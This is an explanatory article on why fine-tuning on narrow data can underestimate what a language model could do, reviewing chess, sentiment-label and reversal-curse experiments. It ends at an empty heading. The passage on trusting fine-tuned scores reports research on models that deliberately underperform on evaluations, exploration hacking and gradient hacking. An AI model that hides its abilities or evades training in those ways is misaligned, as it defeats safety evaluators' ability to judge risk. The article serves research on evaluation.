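# Narrow fine-tuning data and the underestimation of what a language model can do

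## What it means to bound a model's capabilities by fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers its developer set during training, and on the prompt, the text a user gives it. With the same weights, a model can produce competent work or nonsense depending on how a request is worded, so a single poor answer is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. Capability elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting it, training it further or giving it tools. AI developers and outside evaluators rely on elicitation when they judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

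Prompting changes a model's output by changing its input, and leaves the weights as they are. The evaluator writes instructions, adds a few worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning, and the effect lasts only while that text is in the prompt. When a model picks up a task from material in the prompt, researchers call it in-context learning.

Fine-tuning changes the weights of an already trained model by training it further on a chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the evaluator supplies questions with example answers, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and similar adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely. SFT requires someone who can produce good answers, while RL requires only a way to recognise them. However, RL has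 nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a good answer.

Evaluators sometimes treat a model's score after fine-tuning as a ceiling on what any prompt could achieve. But the examples used for fine-tuning (the elicitation set) can be much narrower than the full range of tasks and phrasings the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about (the evaluated distribution). If fine-tuning improves the model only on inputs similar to the training examples, its score on the evaluated distribution can be lower than a good prompt would have achieved without fine-tuning.

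### Why evaluators want an upper bound

A safety evaluator wants to know how well a model could perform for a user more patient and ingenious than the evaluator. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluators must be confident that they are not missing abilities that malicious actors could exploit, and the evaluations of the time were extremely likely to fall short of that. A score reached by prompting is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because the next user may find a better prompt and no evaluator can try them all. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on the score a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

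Fine-tuning looks like a good way to get an upper bound on a model's capabilities, partly because evaluators may have access to it when ordinary users do not. That advantage disappears once the weights are public or stolen. *The Elicitation Game* compared elicitation methods on models that researchers had trained to conceal abilities, and found that fine-tuning worked best and that example-based prompting was noticeably less effective.

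### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

Any claim about the limit of a model's capabilities needs a precise definition of "capability". *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines the term informally. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, and a prompt is reasonable only if it does not itself supply the ability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the translations. A capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor if some prompt would elicit it but they do not know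 which one.

Under these definitions, one successful prompt proves that a model has a capability, but no number of failed prompts proves that it lacks one. The definitions also set no clear limit on how much help a prompt may give. A handful of sample translations seems fair, while several thousand would amount to a dictionary. By design, the definitions exclude whatever a model can do only after more training. They cover what a person could exploit through a company's ordinary interface, or what a misaligned model could do unaided. Someone who has the weights and can run a short fine-tuning job may be able to get more out of the model.

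A model's prompt-reachable performance is the best score that any reasonable prompt could get from the unmodified model. The ceiling must be at least this high.

### Why fine-tuning should do at least as well as any prompt

Let θ₀ stand for the original weights and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning. Let S(θ, p) be the model's average score over the evaluated distribution when prompt p precedes every task, and S(θ) the same with no added prompt. With P as the set of reasonable prompts, the claimed bound is

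S(θ₁) ≥ max S(θ₀, p), taken over all p in P.

Nobody can try every prompt to find the best score a model could reach by prompting, but measuring its score after fine-tuning takes only one training run and one test. If the fine-tuned score is at least as high as the best prompted score, and the fine-tuned model scores badly, the evaluator can conclude without searching that no prompt would have done well.

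The argument for the inequality is that fine-tuning can do whatever prompting can, and may do more. The prompt that attains the maximum is the same text in front of every task, so the original model with that prompt follows a fixed rule for turning tasks into answers. An evaluator could then train the weights until the model follows the same rule without the prompt.

Researchers can carry out the copying step directly. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, named it context distillation. They kept a frozen copy of the model that saw a long prompt C, and trained a second copy, without the prompt, to predict the same continuations X. The training minimised

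L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where p₀ is the frozen model, p_θ the one in training, and D_KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This differs from training on the text of the prompt. A model that sees the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt expects 64 next; a model fine-tuned on that list merely becomes more inclined to write lists of numbers. Distillation copies what the prompt does to the model's expectations.

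Askell and colleagues distilled a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen sample conversations into a model, which then did about as well as the prompted model on many of their evaluations, though not all. Human raters preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which the group took as weak evidence of a small loss. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) extended the method to reasoning. The prompted model worked through a problem on a scratch pad, and the researchers trained the same model to give the final answer directly.

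Later versions of context distillation match the prompted model and sometimes beat it. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had the student write its own answers without the prompt and trained it, token by token, towards what the prompted teacher would have written. They tested the method on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box across a grid to a target, using a prompt of tips that the model had drawn from its own earlier games. A model with four billion parameters solved 9.4% of test boards unaided, 48.4% with the tips, 51.6% after ordinary context distillation and 53.9% after the new method. The new method's lead over the prompt is only seven boards out of 128, and the researchers picked the saved version of the model that scored highest on those same boards, so the result is safer to treat as a tie. The evidence for a lead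 is stronger on medical exam questions, where a small Llama model scored 59.4% unprompted, 66.4% with an optimised prompt and 76.3% after distillation. Ye and colleagues attribute such gains to extra training problems that only the student sees.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect fine-tuning to achieve more than prompting. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as evidence given to a fixed predictor. The researchers trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, with a different random bias for each coin, and then tried to adapt them to new targets. For a single coin with a bias of 0.2, a suitable prompt exists in principle, since a long enough run of flips identifies the bias. No prompt can make the predictor expect an even mixture of two coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, because each added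 flip pushes it towards a single bias, but adjusting the weights can. These are toy networks, and the researchers grant that it is hard to tell which tasks are new enough to a frontier model to be beyond the reach of prompts. A safety evaluator can accept an overestimate, though, because a fine-tuned score higher than any prompt could achieve is still a valid upper bound, even if a loose one.

### Two claims in one inequality

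The dominance argument conflates two claims that need different evidence. The first is that some setting of the network's weights performs as well as the best prompt across the whole evaluated distribution. The second, which unlike the first depends on the data, is that training on this particular elicitation set finds such a setting.

The existence claim is in fairly good shape, although the strongest theorem in its favour proves less than one might hope. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, show that a change of weights can absorb a prompt exactly. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and that the input is z without the prompt and z_C with it. Add to W the matrix

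ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖².

Then (W + ΔW)z = Wz_C, so the altered layer treats the unprompted input exactly as the original treated the prompted one. With a further correction for the signal that bypasses the matrix, the construction works layer by layer through the whole network, and on Google's Gemma 3 models it reproduced the prompted output almost perfectly. Because z differs from token to token, Goldwaser and colleagues recompute the patch for every token the model writes, whereas fine-tuning must produce one set of weights for every task. The evidence that one set can come close enough is empirical and comes from the distillation results.

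The claim that training will find the weights is the fragile one, and it can fail even when the data are right. In the Sokoban experiment, Ye and colleagues also tried using the model being trained as the teacher, instead of a frozen copy. The starting model and the game were the same, but the score was 18.8%, against 53.9% with the frozen teacher. Good weights existed, since training with the frozen teacher had found them, but this run did not reach them.

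*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restored the original prompt to models that had already learned to do without it. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 setups. In some of the others the prompt still helped, which suggests that the training had not fully absorbed it. An evaluator who wants to estimate a model's ceiling would therefore do well to score the fine-tuned model both with and without good prompts, since neither score is reliably higher.

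*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) provides a more direct check on the inequality by comparing fine-tuning with attacks that use only the prompt or other input. Fine-tuning was often at least as effective as these attacks, including ones that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private. This supports fine-tuning as a default method, but it doesn't guarantee that the inequality holds for the particular model and ability being tested.

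Narrow data threaten the second claim because SFT rewards the model only for matching the example answers on the example questions. Many settings of the weights do this equally well but behave differently on other questions, and nothing in the training signal favours the settings that also do well there. Greenblatt and colleagues write this situation as supp(D_elicit) ⊊ supp(D_lock), meaning that the problems for which the evaluator has demonstrations are a strict subset of those on which the evaluator wants to measure the ability. Whether the improvement spreads to the remaining problems depends on how the model generalises, which the dominance argument does not cover.

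Context distillation avoids this problem only because its users choose their training data well. Ye and colleagues, for example, trained on Sokoban boards and tested on more Sokoban boards. In the standard procedure for distilling a document, as *RoDeL* (2026) describes it, a model generates questions from the document, a teacher answers them with the document in view, and a student learns those answers without it. If the questions skipped a chapter, the student would presumably be weak on that chapter, however faithfully it copied the teacher's answers.

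### An invented example with four slices

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a capability consists of four equally important slices, A to D, and the best prompt scores 60% on each. An evaluator who does not know this prompt has demonstrations only for slice A and fine-tunes the model on those.

| Invented scores | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, best prompt | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
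| Model fine-tuned on slice A | 70% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 36.25% |

The evaluator who tests on all four slices reports a ceiling of about 36%, which is about 24 points below the 60% a user could reach with the right prompt. If the evaluator instead tests on fresh questions from slice A, the score is 70%, higher than any prompt can achieve on that slice, so there is no reason to suspect a problem. A held-out test set will not reveal the underestimate if it comes from the same slice as the training data.

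For the inequality to hold with 70% on slice A, the other three slices would have to average about 57%, so most of the effect of training would have to carry over to them.

Reporting the higher of the fine-tuned score and the best score from prompting also doesn't help much, because it corrects the bound only if the evaluator has already found the 60% prompt. Fine-tuning was meant to cover prompts that nobody has found.

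### Missing coverage, weak demonstrations and damage

A fine-tuned model can score lower than the same model could with prompting for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy. In the invented example, the training data probably didn't cover slices B, C and D, because training raised the score on slice A and left the others roughly where an unprompted model would have been. Adding demonstrations from those three slices would help, but adding more from A would not.

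Weak demonstrations lower the score even where coverage is complete, because SFT teaches the model to answer as the examples do. Greenblatt and colleagues found that, however many demonstrations from a weaker model they used, their test models still performed below their actual ability. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge and hacking skills, because that evaluation fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Demonstrations from human experts can also fall short. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on one set of research-engineering tasks checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training such an agent to work like a person might remove the habit that makes it effective. The remedy is either better examples or RL, and RL lets the model keep methods that no demonstrator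 would use.

Damage means that training on one thing makes the model worse at another. To distinguish it from missing coverage, we also need the unprompted model's score before training. If that score was already 25% on slices B, C and D, the training had no effect there, but if it was 40%, the training did harm. The harm was slight in the distillation experiments. After Ye and colleagues trained a small model on a navigation game, its accuracy on a separate test of following instructions fell from 67.3% to 65.4% with the ordinary method and to 66.7% with theirs. Those runs lasted only 50 steps, though, so we can't infer much from them about heavier training.

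### The case for trusting the fine-tuned score

Greenblatt and colleagues cite the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger among those who argued that fine-tuning could avoid the failures of prompting. His 2023 argument is mainly about a model that underperforms on purpose. If the evaluator only prompts, a model that recognises the test can deliberately answer badly. If the evaluator trains the model on the task itself, training can correct those bad answers. Under RL, the model can still escape correction by never trying the successful approach, which leaves nothing to reward. Hubinger calls this exploration hacking. SFT prevents it because the good answers come from outside the model. The remaining risk is gradient hacking, in which a model arranges its own thinking so that training fails to change it. Hubinger considers this so difficult that evaluators can probably trust such tests until models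 are well beyond human ability.

*Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a mechanical reason for similar hopes. A model has much control over the words it produces but no such control over the training algorithm, which calculates which weights to shift without using the model's reasoning.

In reply, Redwood Research says it expects failures more "boring" than gradient hacking, and that these should be the first concern: a model may do better with inhuman strategies than by copying people, there may be too few demonstrations, and training may not easily reach some abilities, such as learning over a month of continuous work. It also asks whether the training and test sets are alike enough for a fault in one to show up in the other.

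Hubinger explicitly limits his confidence in SFT to cases where the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the test questions, and the FAR.AI talk attaches a similar condition. The example of the invented capability doesn't meet this condition, so it isn't a counterexample to his argument. With enough random draws, all four slices of the capability would turn up in training. But the condition is hard to meet in practice. In Hubinger's illustration, the evaluator randomly splits a set of multiple-choice questions about developing biological weapons into a training half and a test half. The split guarantees that the two halves resemble each other, but both may still be unlike a request to plan an experiment or to find out why one failed.

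## Chess with GPT-3.5: the same games in two formats

Training and test questions can come from the same source and still present the task in a form that the model handles badly. Theodore Chapman tested this with chess in *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* (2024), an early direct challenge to the idea that a fine-tuned score is an upper limit on what a model can do. Chapman did the work under Evan Hubinger's supervision in a training programme for alignment researchers. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model that newer systems have long superseded, so the design of the experiment matters more now than how well the model played.

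### One block of moves or a series of messages

Chess suits this kind of test because the same game can be written in several ways without adding or removing information. Standard algebraic notation records each move by its piece and destination square, so a game might begin "1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4". In what Chapman calls tournament notation, one user message contained the whole game so far, and the model replied with the next move. In the move-by-move format, each of the opponent's moves was a separate user message, and the model's earlier moves appeared as its replies. A person reading the second format instead of the first would only have to skip a couple of lines after each move.

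The test positions came from about 6,000 human games on the website Lichess, about 500 games between versions of the chess engine Stockfish set to different strengths, and about 300 games played by OpenAI models. Chapman picked a random point in each game, no earlier than the third turn, and asked for the next move.

The main measure was the share of replies that broke the rules of chess. The second was regret, Stockfish's estimate of how much worse the position became than if Stockfish had chosen the move. Regret varied a lot from move to move and has no value for an illegal move. To compare prompts fairly, Chapman used only positions in which none of the compared models had moved illegally, which left out many of the hardest ones. The evidence is therefore more about keeping track of the board than about choosing strong moves.

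### Before fine-tuning

Among the prompts that nearly always produced a recognisable chess move, the best led to illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst a little over 25%. Even 5% is high for chess, because if errors were independent, a player with that rate would get through 40 moves without an illegal one only about 13% of the time.

Changes to the prompt's wording had effects that would have been hard to predict. The basic prompt cast the model as a chess tutor playing at an Elo rating of 2000, a strong amateur level. Removing the rating changed little. Repeating the task at the end of the user's message helped a great deal, but adding three sample outputs made the results much worse. This may be partly because one of the samples, "aRxd3#", is not valid notation (the piece letter should come first).

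Chapman also found that the model did markedly better on games between strong players than on games between weak ones. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes the same tendency in chess-playing language models, where a history of weak moves biases a model towards weak continuations. A model trained to predict text has learned to imitate bad players as well as good ones.

An earlier forum post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, had already got ChatGPT to play well with a prompt that told it to play as a grandmaster and supplied the full record of the game before every move. The post puts its play at roughly the level of a decent club player who cannot see the board, and concludes that ChatGPT had fully internalised the rules.

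### After fine-tuning

Chapman rejects a natural argument that fine-tuning should remove such differences. According to this argument, the model already learned to play chess during its enormously expensive original training, so fine-tuning only has to get a description of the position to the part of the network that plays. A short training run should manage that for any sensible format, whereas improving the play itself would take far more work. Fine-tuned scores should therefore rise quickly to about the same level in every format and stay there.

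Chapman fine-tuned a separate copy of gpt-3.5-turbo on each prompt using best-of-N training, in which the model generates several answers to each question, a judge picks the best, and the model learns to imitate it.

The argument held up for differences of wording. The prompts that showed the game as one block gave quite different results from one another before training and nearly the same results afterwards. But the illegal-move rates after training still fell into two clear clusters, one for each format, with the move-by-move models doing worse. Those models also did worse on regret, though the difference was less clear.

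Chapman also counted how often each pair of models chose the same move in the same position. This comparison is useful because two models with similar error rates could still play quite differently. The five models trained on tournament notation agreed with one another more than any other group did, which suggests that they had arrived at much the same way of playing. The models trained on the move-by-move format showed no such convergence. They agreed with the tournament-trained models less often than the untrained model did when it received the game as one block, so changing the format without any training did more to bring out this way of playing than training in the wrong format.

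None of the fine-tuned chat models matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. Without fine-tuning, it made illegal moves about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White. Chapman gave it the game under a header for a world championship match that already listed the model's side as the winner. Carlini, in *chess llm*, used a similar header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen. He thought the high ratings in it made little difference, but did not test this systematically.

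This gap isn't evidence against the bound, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct has different weights from gpt-3.5-turbo. Chapman infers that either the chat format or the training that turned the model into a chat assistant lowered performance. If the training had damaged the ability, no prompt could have recovered it from gpt-3.5-turbo, and a low fine-tuned score would have been correct.

### Which bound the experiment tests

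Chapman considers many people who each fine-tune a model in whatever format occurs to them. One of them may happen on a better format than the evaluator's, which would make the evaluator's score too low. The two clusters directly support this claim. But the claim is broader than the inequality, which would fail only if the move-by-move models scored worse after training than the *unmodified* model did with its best prompt. The agreement figures are weak evidence that they did, because they measure similarity of play, and two models can play differently without one being worse.

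The experiment also tests the bound, but not transfer. Chapman tested each model in the format it was trained on, so the results don't show whether training on one format improves play in the other. The training data matched the test, unlike in the invented example with four slices, and only a second format exposed the problem.

### Would more data close the gap?

Fabien Roger, one of the researchers behind the password-locked models, commented on the post that its title overstated the results. He thought gpt-3.5-turbo might need many more examples to play in an unfamiliar format, but he would have been surprised if it needed a huge number. He asked how many examples Chapman had used, how large N was and whether each result came from a single run. In his own experiments, fine-tuning had been far too weak when he chose the wrong learning rate or made too few passes through the data. He also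 suspected OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusted only a small add-on to the weights, which would limit what customers could achieve. Chapman adopted the title Roger proposed, *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024).

One of Roger's questions suggests another possible explanation. In best-of-N training, the examples can be only as good as the best move the model proposes. If the move-by-move prompts led to worse proposals, those models may have learned from worse examples, and the examples would be more to blame than the format. Chapman writes that the training data were held constant, which would rule this out if every model learned the same target moves. The post does not give N or describe how the candidates were produced, so this explanation remains possible.

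Enough data would very probably close the gap. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) fine-tuned language models with 28 million and 125 million parameters on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples, and the models learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems. Fine-tuning on amounts near the top of that range is closer to teaching a model chess than to revealing what it could already do. A safety evaluator could accept the resulting overestimate of the model's existing ability, but evaluators of dangerous abilities seldom have a million good examples.

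Roger's objection therefore weakens Chapman's original title more than the practical warning. The same procedure was enough for five differently worded prompts in one format but not in the other. An evaluator who had tried only the move-by-move format would have seen legal play improve and might well have stopped there. The disagreement among the move-by-move models could have warned the evaluator, because training that ends too soon can also be expected to produce it. Agreement would have been weaker evidence that the training was sufficient, since several models can learn the same mediocre play.

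A second commenter said that small changes in a fine-tuning setup often have large effects, whatever the format, so nobody should treat one run as an upper bound. The commenter still found it plausible that a determined effort at fine-tuning gets more out of a model than an equally determined effort at prompting. Chapman's results are compatible with that, provided the fine-tuning effort includes trying different formats.

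### Is chess notation a special case?

Roger's other objection was that chess may be unusual. GPT-3.5 had probably been trained on a vast number of games in exactly one notation, so a different layout might make it play worse, much as GPT-4 reasons worse when it has to write in an encoded alphabet. An OpenAI paper quoted in Willison (2024) gives this some support, saying that GPT-4's original training data included games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual file format for chess, all between players rated 1800 or higher.

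Chess is probably an extreme case, because few skills appear in training data in such a uniform format. But the same problem can arise with any skill, because a model learns each one from particular kinds of documents, and an evaluator's test may look quite different from them.

Later work on prompting shows how much of a chat model's weakness at chess came from the conversation format. In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight found that most language models played terribly, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the exception, and then looked for prompts that would help the others. By Willison's account, GPT-4o played almost as well as the older model when the prompt included three examples of a game record with a valid next move and told the model to write out all the previous moves before adding its own. Writing out the moves puts the game back into a single block directly before the new move, which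 is the format used in the model's training data. Chapman's fine-tuned models could not do this because they had learned to reply with only a move. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing.

Nobody appears to have repeated Chapman's comparison of fine-tuning formats on a newer model. In the closest recent test, *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three open models with three to eight billion parameters on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each prompt gave the position in a compact code called FEN and listed the legal moves. Supplying the full game history or writing the moves in another notation brought no measurable improvement. Puzzle accuracy levelled off at 25–30% or below with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas a system rated about 1800 solves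 66.5%.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models never learned enough chess in their original training for RL to bring out. They infer a missing ability from a low score after fine-tuning, and Chapman's results call that inference into question. But they also tested the untuned models separately, giving them a position and between one and five moves and asking for the resulting position. Every model scored 0%. The test isn't decisive, because the models may have been unused to writing positions in this notation, but it makes it less likely that they had a chess ability that a different format would reveal.

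The list of legal moves may matter too, because it removes the task on which Chapman's two formats differed most. Results from *ChessArena* (2025), a set of chess tests for language models, fit this explanation. In its fast-play mode, including the move history changed scores by only 1% to 5%. But when the models received no list of legal moves, writing the history in PGN improved their play, probably because PGN resembled their training data.

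Format still affects models that reason at length before answering, though the effect can be small. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, at its low-effort setting. Adding the previous moves to the prompt improved its win–loss score by 3.4% and cut its rate of serious mistakes by 9.6%. In a simpler setup, where the model only had to make a move without first requesting information, adding them had no effect or slightly hurt its play. Some evaluators now avoid choosing between formats, as in *Game Arena* (2026), which gives models both the current position in FEN and the complete history in PGN on every turn.

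### Tweets with four sets of labels

After five more months of work, Chapman published a follow-up that does test transfer. The task was to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative. gpt-4o-mini, another small OpenAI model, can do this without training if the instructions are clear, but Chapman made them deliberately unclear. He told the model only to evaluate the text and output its evaluation, so it had to learn from the training examples what kind of evaluation to give and how to express it.

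Chapman trained three models on each of four sets of labels for the same 256 tweets, then tested them on two tasks that differed from the training data. In one, the prompt and the tweets were in French. In the other, Chapman prompted the model to output the opposite of its evaluation.

| Label for positive | Label for negative | Transferred to French | Ever transferred to the opposite instruction |
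|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Positive | Negative | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Horizontal | Vertical | Yes | No |

All four sets of labels worked on new tweets of the original kind, so an ordinary held-out test would not have distinguished them, and neither would the French test. The difference appeared only when the instruction changed. Sensible labels may let the model use its existing concept of sentiment, which it can also reverse on request, while arbitrary labels may lead it to learn a fixed response. Chapman declines to offer an explanation of this kind, arguing that one could easily invent a story to fit any result.

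The word "ever" in the table means that Chapman looked for the best performance at any point during training, so stopping at the wrong moment does not explain the two failures. The successes also reflect the best point in training, and an evaluator who saved the model at another point might have missed them. The experiment is very small, its examples are nearly uniform, and no evaluator would choose "Horizontal" to mean positive. Chapman acknowledges that a more varied dataset might not have the same weakness.

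Chapman had hoped to use this work to overturn published evaluations of real models, but reports no success so far. A more ambitious attempt used puzzles in which a row of cells changes according to a fixed rule. It was meant to test a remedy in which the training examples vary in as many respects as possible, so that a general solution becomes easier to learn than a narrow one. Chapman calls the results underwhelming. Other researchers have since had more success using varied instructions on Sokoban.

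## Reversed facts: learning from the prompt against learning from training

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared giving a model the same information in the prompt and through fine-tuning, which neither of Chapman's experiments did. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer ones. They made up the facts so that the model could not already know them, and asked questions whose answers followed from the facts but were not stated among them. The model usually did better with the facts in its prompt. On one dataset, it scored close to perfect that way and close to zero after fine-tuning.

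### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models, unlike people, do not learn a fact in both directions when they are trained on it in only one. A model trained only on sentences that put the name first, such as "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", may be able to answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?", but it does no better than chance on "Who was the first woman to travel to space?"

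They tested this by fine-tuning models on short statements about fictional celebrities. When the training sentences put the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of questions that started from the description. When the training sentences put the name first, it got none of those questions right and gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, but all the paraphrases kept the original order. Expanding the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples did not help either.

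The models can do the logic. If the fact is in the prompt, they reverse it without trouble.

### Four sets of invented facts

Lampinen and colleagues studied this difference systematically. In one condition, they put the training documents in the prompt before each question. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on the documents for 200 to 1,000 steps and asked the question alone. In both, they scored the model by which of several possible answers it assigned the highest probability, without showing it the options.

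Their first dataset, the fictional celebrities, had 3,600 training examples. One group of celebrities always appeared with the name before the description. Another group appeared in both orders, in separate examples, so the data contained plenty of evidence that such facts can be reversed. The test gave a description from the name-first group and compared the right name with three wrong ones. The model was nearly always right when the dataset was in its prompt, but nearly always wrong after plain fine-tuning, although guessing would have scored 25%. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce as answers during training, whatever the description.

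The gap was smaller on a hundred nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model had to decide whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. The nonsense words may have made prompting less effective. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with invented words, accuracy with the dataset in the prompt fell considerably.

Another dataset had 69 syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", for example, the model had to pick "All troff are yomp" among six candidate statements. Fine-tuning beat chance, but prompting did much better. Fine-tuning may have beaten chance because simple word associations give the right answer for some kinds of syllogism, though they are misleading for most others, such as those with "some" in place of "all".

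The most realistic dataset described an invented hierarchy of 110 categories. The researchers took the structure from real animals and objects and replaced the words, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They wrote 2,200 short encyclopedia-style documents about these categories. Some questions rephrased a stated fact, some reversed one (from "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds"), and some required combining two facts to conclude that gruds are rony. Prompting was moderately better than fine-tuning overall. Both methods did poorly on the hardest questions, which were about categories for which the documents stated only the parent category and everything else had to be inferred.

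The comparison was slightly uneven because, on the largest datasets, the prompt held only a random eighth of the documents, as the model handled longer prompts badly. The documents repeated many facts, so leaving the rest out may have made little difference, and any lost information would have made prompting look worse. Model size mattered more. With a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on some of the hierarchy questions, including the syllogisms.

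### When other facts support the reversal

Fine-tuned models failed completely on the celebrity reversals but scored above chance on reversals in the hierarchy, probably because the hierarchy offers other ways to reach the answer. Suppose the training data include "birds include eagles" and the question is whether eagles are a type of bird. If the documents also mention that eagles have wings, the model can connect eagles with birds without reversing the original statement.

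Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, tested this explanation by training models from scratch on a larger hierarchy. The models did fairly well on reversals when associations of this kind could point to the answer. They did worse when the wrong answers came from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one and so shared most of its associations. An evaluator who uses wrong answers that are easy to rule out could therefore conclude, mistakenly, that a model has generalised from its training.

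### Adding the missing inferences

Lampinen and colleagues' remedy is to improve the model's training data using its ability to reason from a prompt. They first give the model one training sentence at a time, with worked examples of rephrasing and reversal, and ask for everything that follows from it. Then they put the whole dataset in the prompt, pick one document and ask the model what follows from it given the others. Finally, they fine-tune the model on the original documents and all these inferences.

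The result matched prompting on the celebrity reversals and beat it on the nonsense comparisons, the syllogisms and many of the hierarchy questions. The held-out categories remained difficult.

This is good evidence that the coverage of the training data was the problem. The model, the training method and the underlying facts were the same as before, and everything in the extra sentences already followed from the documents. Changing the weights could evidently store a reversed fact, but the original data had never required it.

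Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the model instead of the data. They prepared a small Llama model so that a single training step on a passage would have much the same effect as reading the passage in the prompt. On questions about short texts, the unprepared model scored 87.7% with the text in its prompt and 47.3% after one training step on it. Preparation raised the score after training to 58.6%, or to 72.0% when the step adjusted only a small add-on to the weights. The prepared model also did substantially better on reversed facts, though not as well as with prompting.

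However, the remedy works by adding training examples very like the test questions, which an evaluator can do only after working out which kinds of question are missing. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested whether the benefit extends to other facts. They taught the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash two invented hierarchies and added inferences for only one of them. On the other, the model did no better than after plain fine-tuning, so practice at reversing some facts had not taught it to reverse facts in general.

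The layout of the added sentences matters too, as it did with chess notation. Lampinen and colleagues got more from them by splitting each document into single sentences and training on each one separately. If a document states a fact and then its reversal, the first sentence makes the second easy to predict, so training has little to correct. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found an extreme version of this in *New News*. Training models on questions and answers about an invented news item worked well, but when they repeated the training with the news item placed before each question, almost all the learning disappeared.

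### Why training stores only one direction

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for the mechanism by varying what the model has to predict. In ordinary training, the model predicts only the next word. They also hid words in a sentence and trained the model to restore them, which lets later words help predict earlier ones. A Gemma model with four billion parameters then answered 45% of the reversed celebrity questions correctly, compared with almost none after ordinary training. But if the hidden words never included the celebrity's name, accuracy went back to 0%. Inside the network, a fact and its reversal looked no more closely linked than two unrelated facts, so the model seems to have learned each reversal as an additional fact.

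*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical result in the same direction. Ma, Huang and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer trained only on forward facts, such as "Alice's husband is Bob", gives the correct answer to a reversed question the same score as a wrong answer of the same type. Asked who Bob's wife is, the model scores Alice no higher than any other wife.

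The same paper also shows that a model can sometimes learn to reverse facts without training on the reversed versions. Adding sentences that state an identity, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", makes h positive. In a pretrained model with a billion parameters, adding them raised accuracy on reversals from near zero, but only to about 50%. The proof depends on simplifying assumptions, including that "husband" and "wife" point in exactly opposite directions in the model's internal space. The experimental result is harder to dismiss, though it is in some tension with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the name has to be hidden during training. Sentences that seem to carry no information can apparently sometimes change how a model generalises, but an evaluator would have had no obvious reason to include them.

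### Replications and a contrary result

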